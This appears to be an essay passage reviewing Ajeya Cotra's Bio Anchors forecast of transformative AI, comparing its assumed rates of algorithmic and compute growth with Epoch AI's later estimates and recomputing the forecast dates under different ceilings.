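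Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, complained that the report was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. According to the retrospective, this is wrong because one can know that computing will keep getting cheaper without knowing when it will be cheap enough. His passing remark that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers turned out to matter more than his complaint about Moore's law.

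### The constant that was furthest off

Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best one from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They found a similar rate, a halving every 13 months over 21 years, for software that solves a type of optimisation problem. Older work by Grace on six other areas suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

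Cotra then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could directly tune a classifier to score well on one benchmark, but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative system. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." In the simplified version with no ceiling, keeping the original 16 months would have given a date of 2040 instead of 2049.

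Even a halving time of 16 months now looks too long, since an Epoch AI estimate from December 2022, cited by Hadshar, has algorithms halving the computing requirement every nine months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecasts with Epoch's more recent figures, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. The report card covers Cotra's model and its successor, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 through Open Philanthropy. Davidson added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

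| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Computation and algorithms together | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Both models left out the lengthening of training runs, which also added to growth. The forecast for algorithmic progress had by far the largest error. Over ten years, growth of 1.3x a year multiplies efficiency by about 14, while growth of 3x a year multiplies it by about 59,000.

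The retrospective attributes the error to the choice of task. Measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task's difficulty, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy and most of the large efficiency gains had already been found. On this account, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, because she expected progress to be slower on the hardest problems than on a classifier, and it was faster.

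Her forecast for 2025, however, was close. It assumed a $1 billion run at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶. Two errors may have offset each other, because in 2022 she raised her figure for operations per dollar nearly tenfold and came to doubt that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

### The recomputed date

Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives about 2030. The simplified version of Cotra's model also gives about 2030 if algorithms can keep improving. The table uses Epoch's rates, with physical compute growing 3.6x a year until a training run costs 1% of GDP.

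| Constants | No ceiling on algorithms | Ceiling of 100,000-fold | Ceiling of 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2049 | 2049 | 2049 |
| Measured growth in physical compute only | 2049 | 2049 | 2049 |
| Measured algorithmic progress only | 2033 | 2038 | 2048 |
| Both measured rates | 2031 | 2033 | 2048 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change in the forecast date, as the retrospective also concludes. But Cotra's ceilings, which got much less attention than her rates, can cancel nearly all of that change. The 2031 date requires algorithms about 170,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, which is more than the highest ceiling she allowed. It also requires spending nearly $300 billion on one training run.

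The recalculated date of 2030 also depends on the assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. With the new growth rates but the old requirement, the date in Davidson's model moved only from 2040 to late 2034. The 2.5% figure is hard to check, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to prefer 2030 to the mid-2030s.

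Epoch AI built a model with the same overall structure as Cotra's, but it estimates how much computation transformative AI requires from how well language models predict text, rather than from biology. With its default values, it gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. This result gives some support to Cotra's general approach, but both models assume that enough computation, used well enough, will produce transformative AI.

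The measured rates do not show whether 10³⁵ is the right target. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the forecast date moves back by about 13 years at Cotra's original rates but only five at the measured rates. The five-year delay holds only if algorithms keep improving threefold every year until 2036, when they would be nearly 40 million times as efficient as in 2020.
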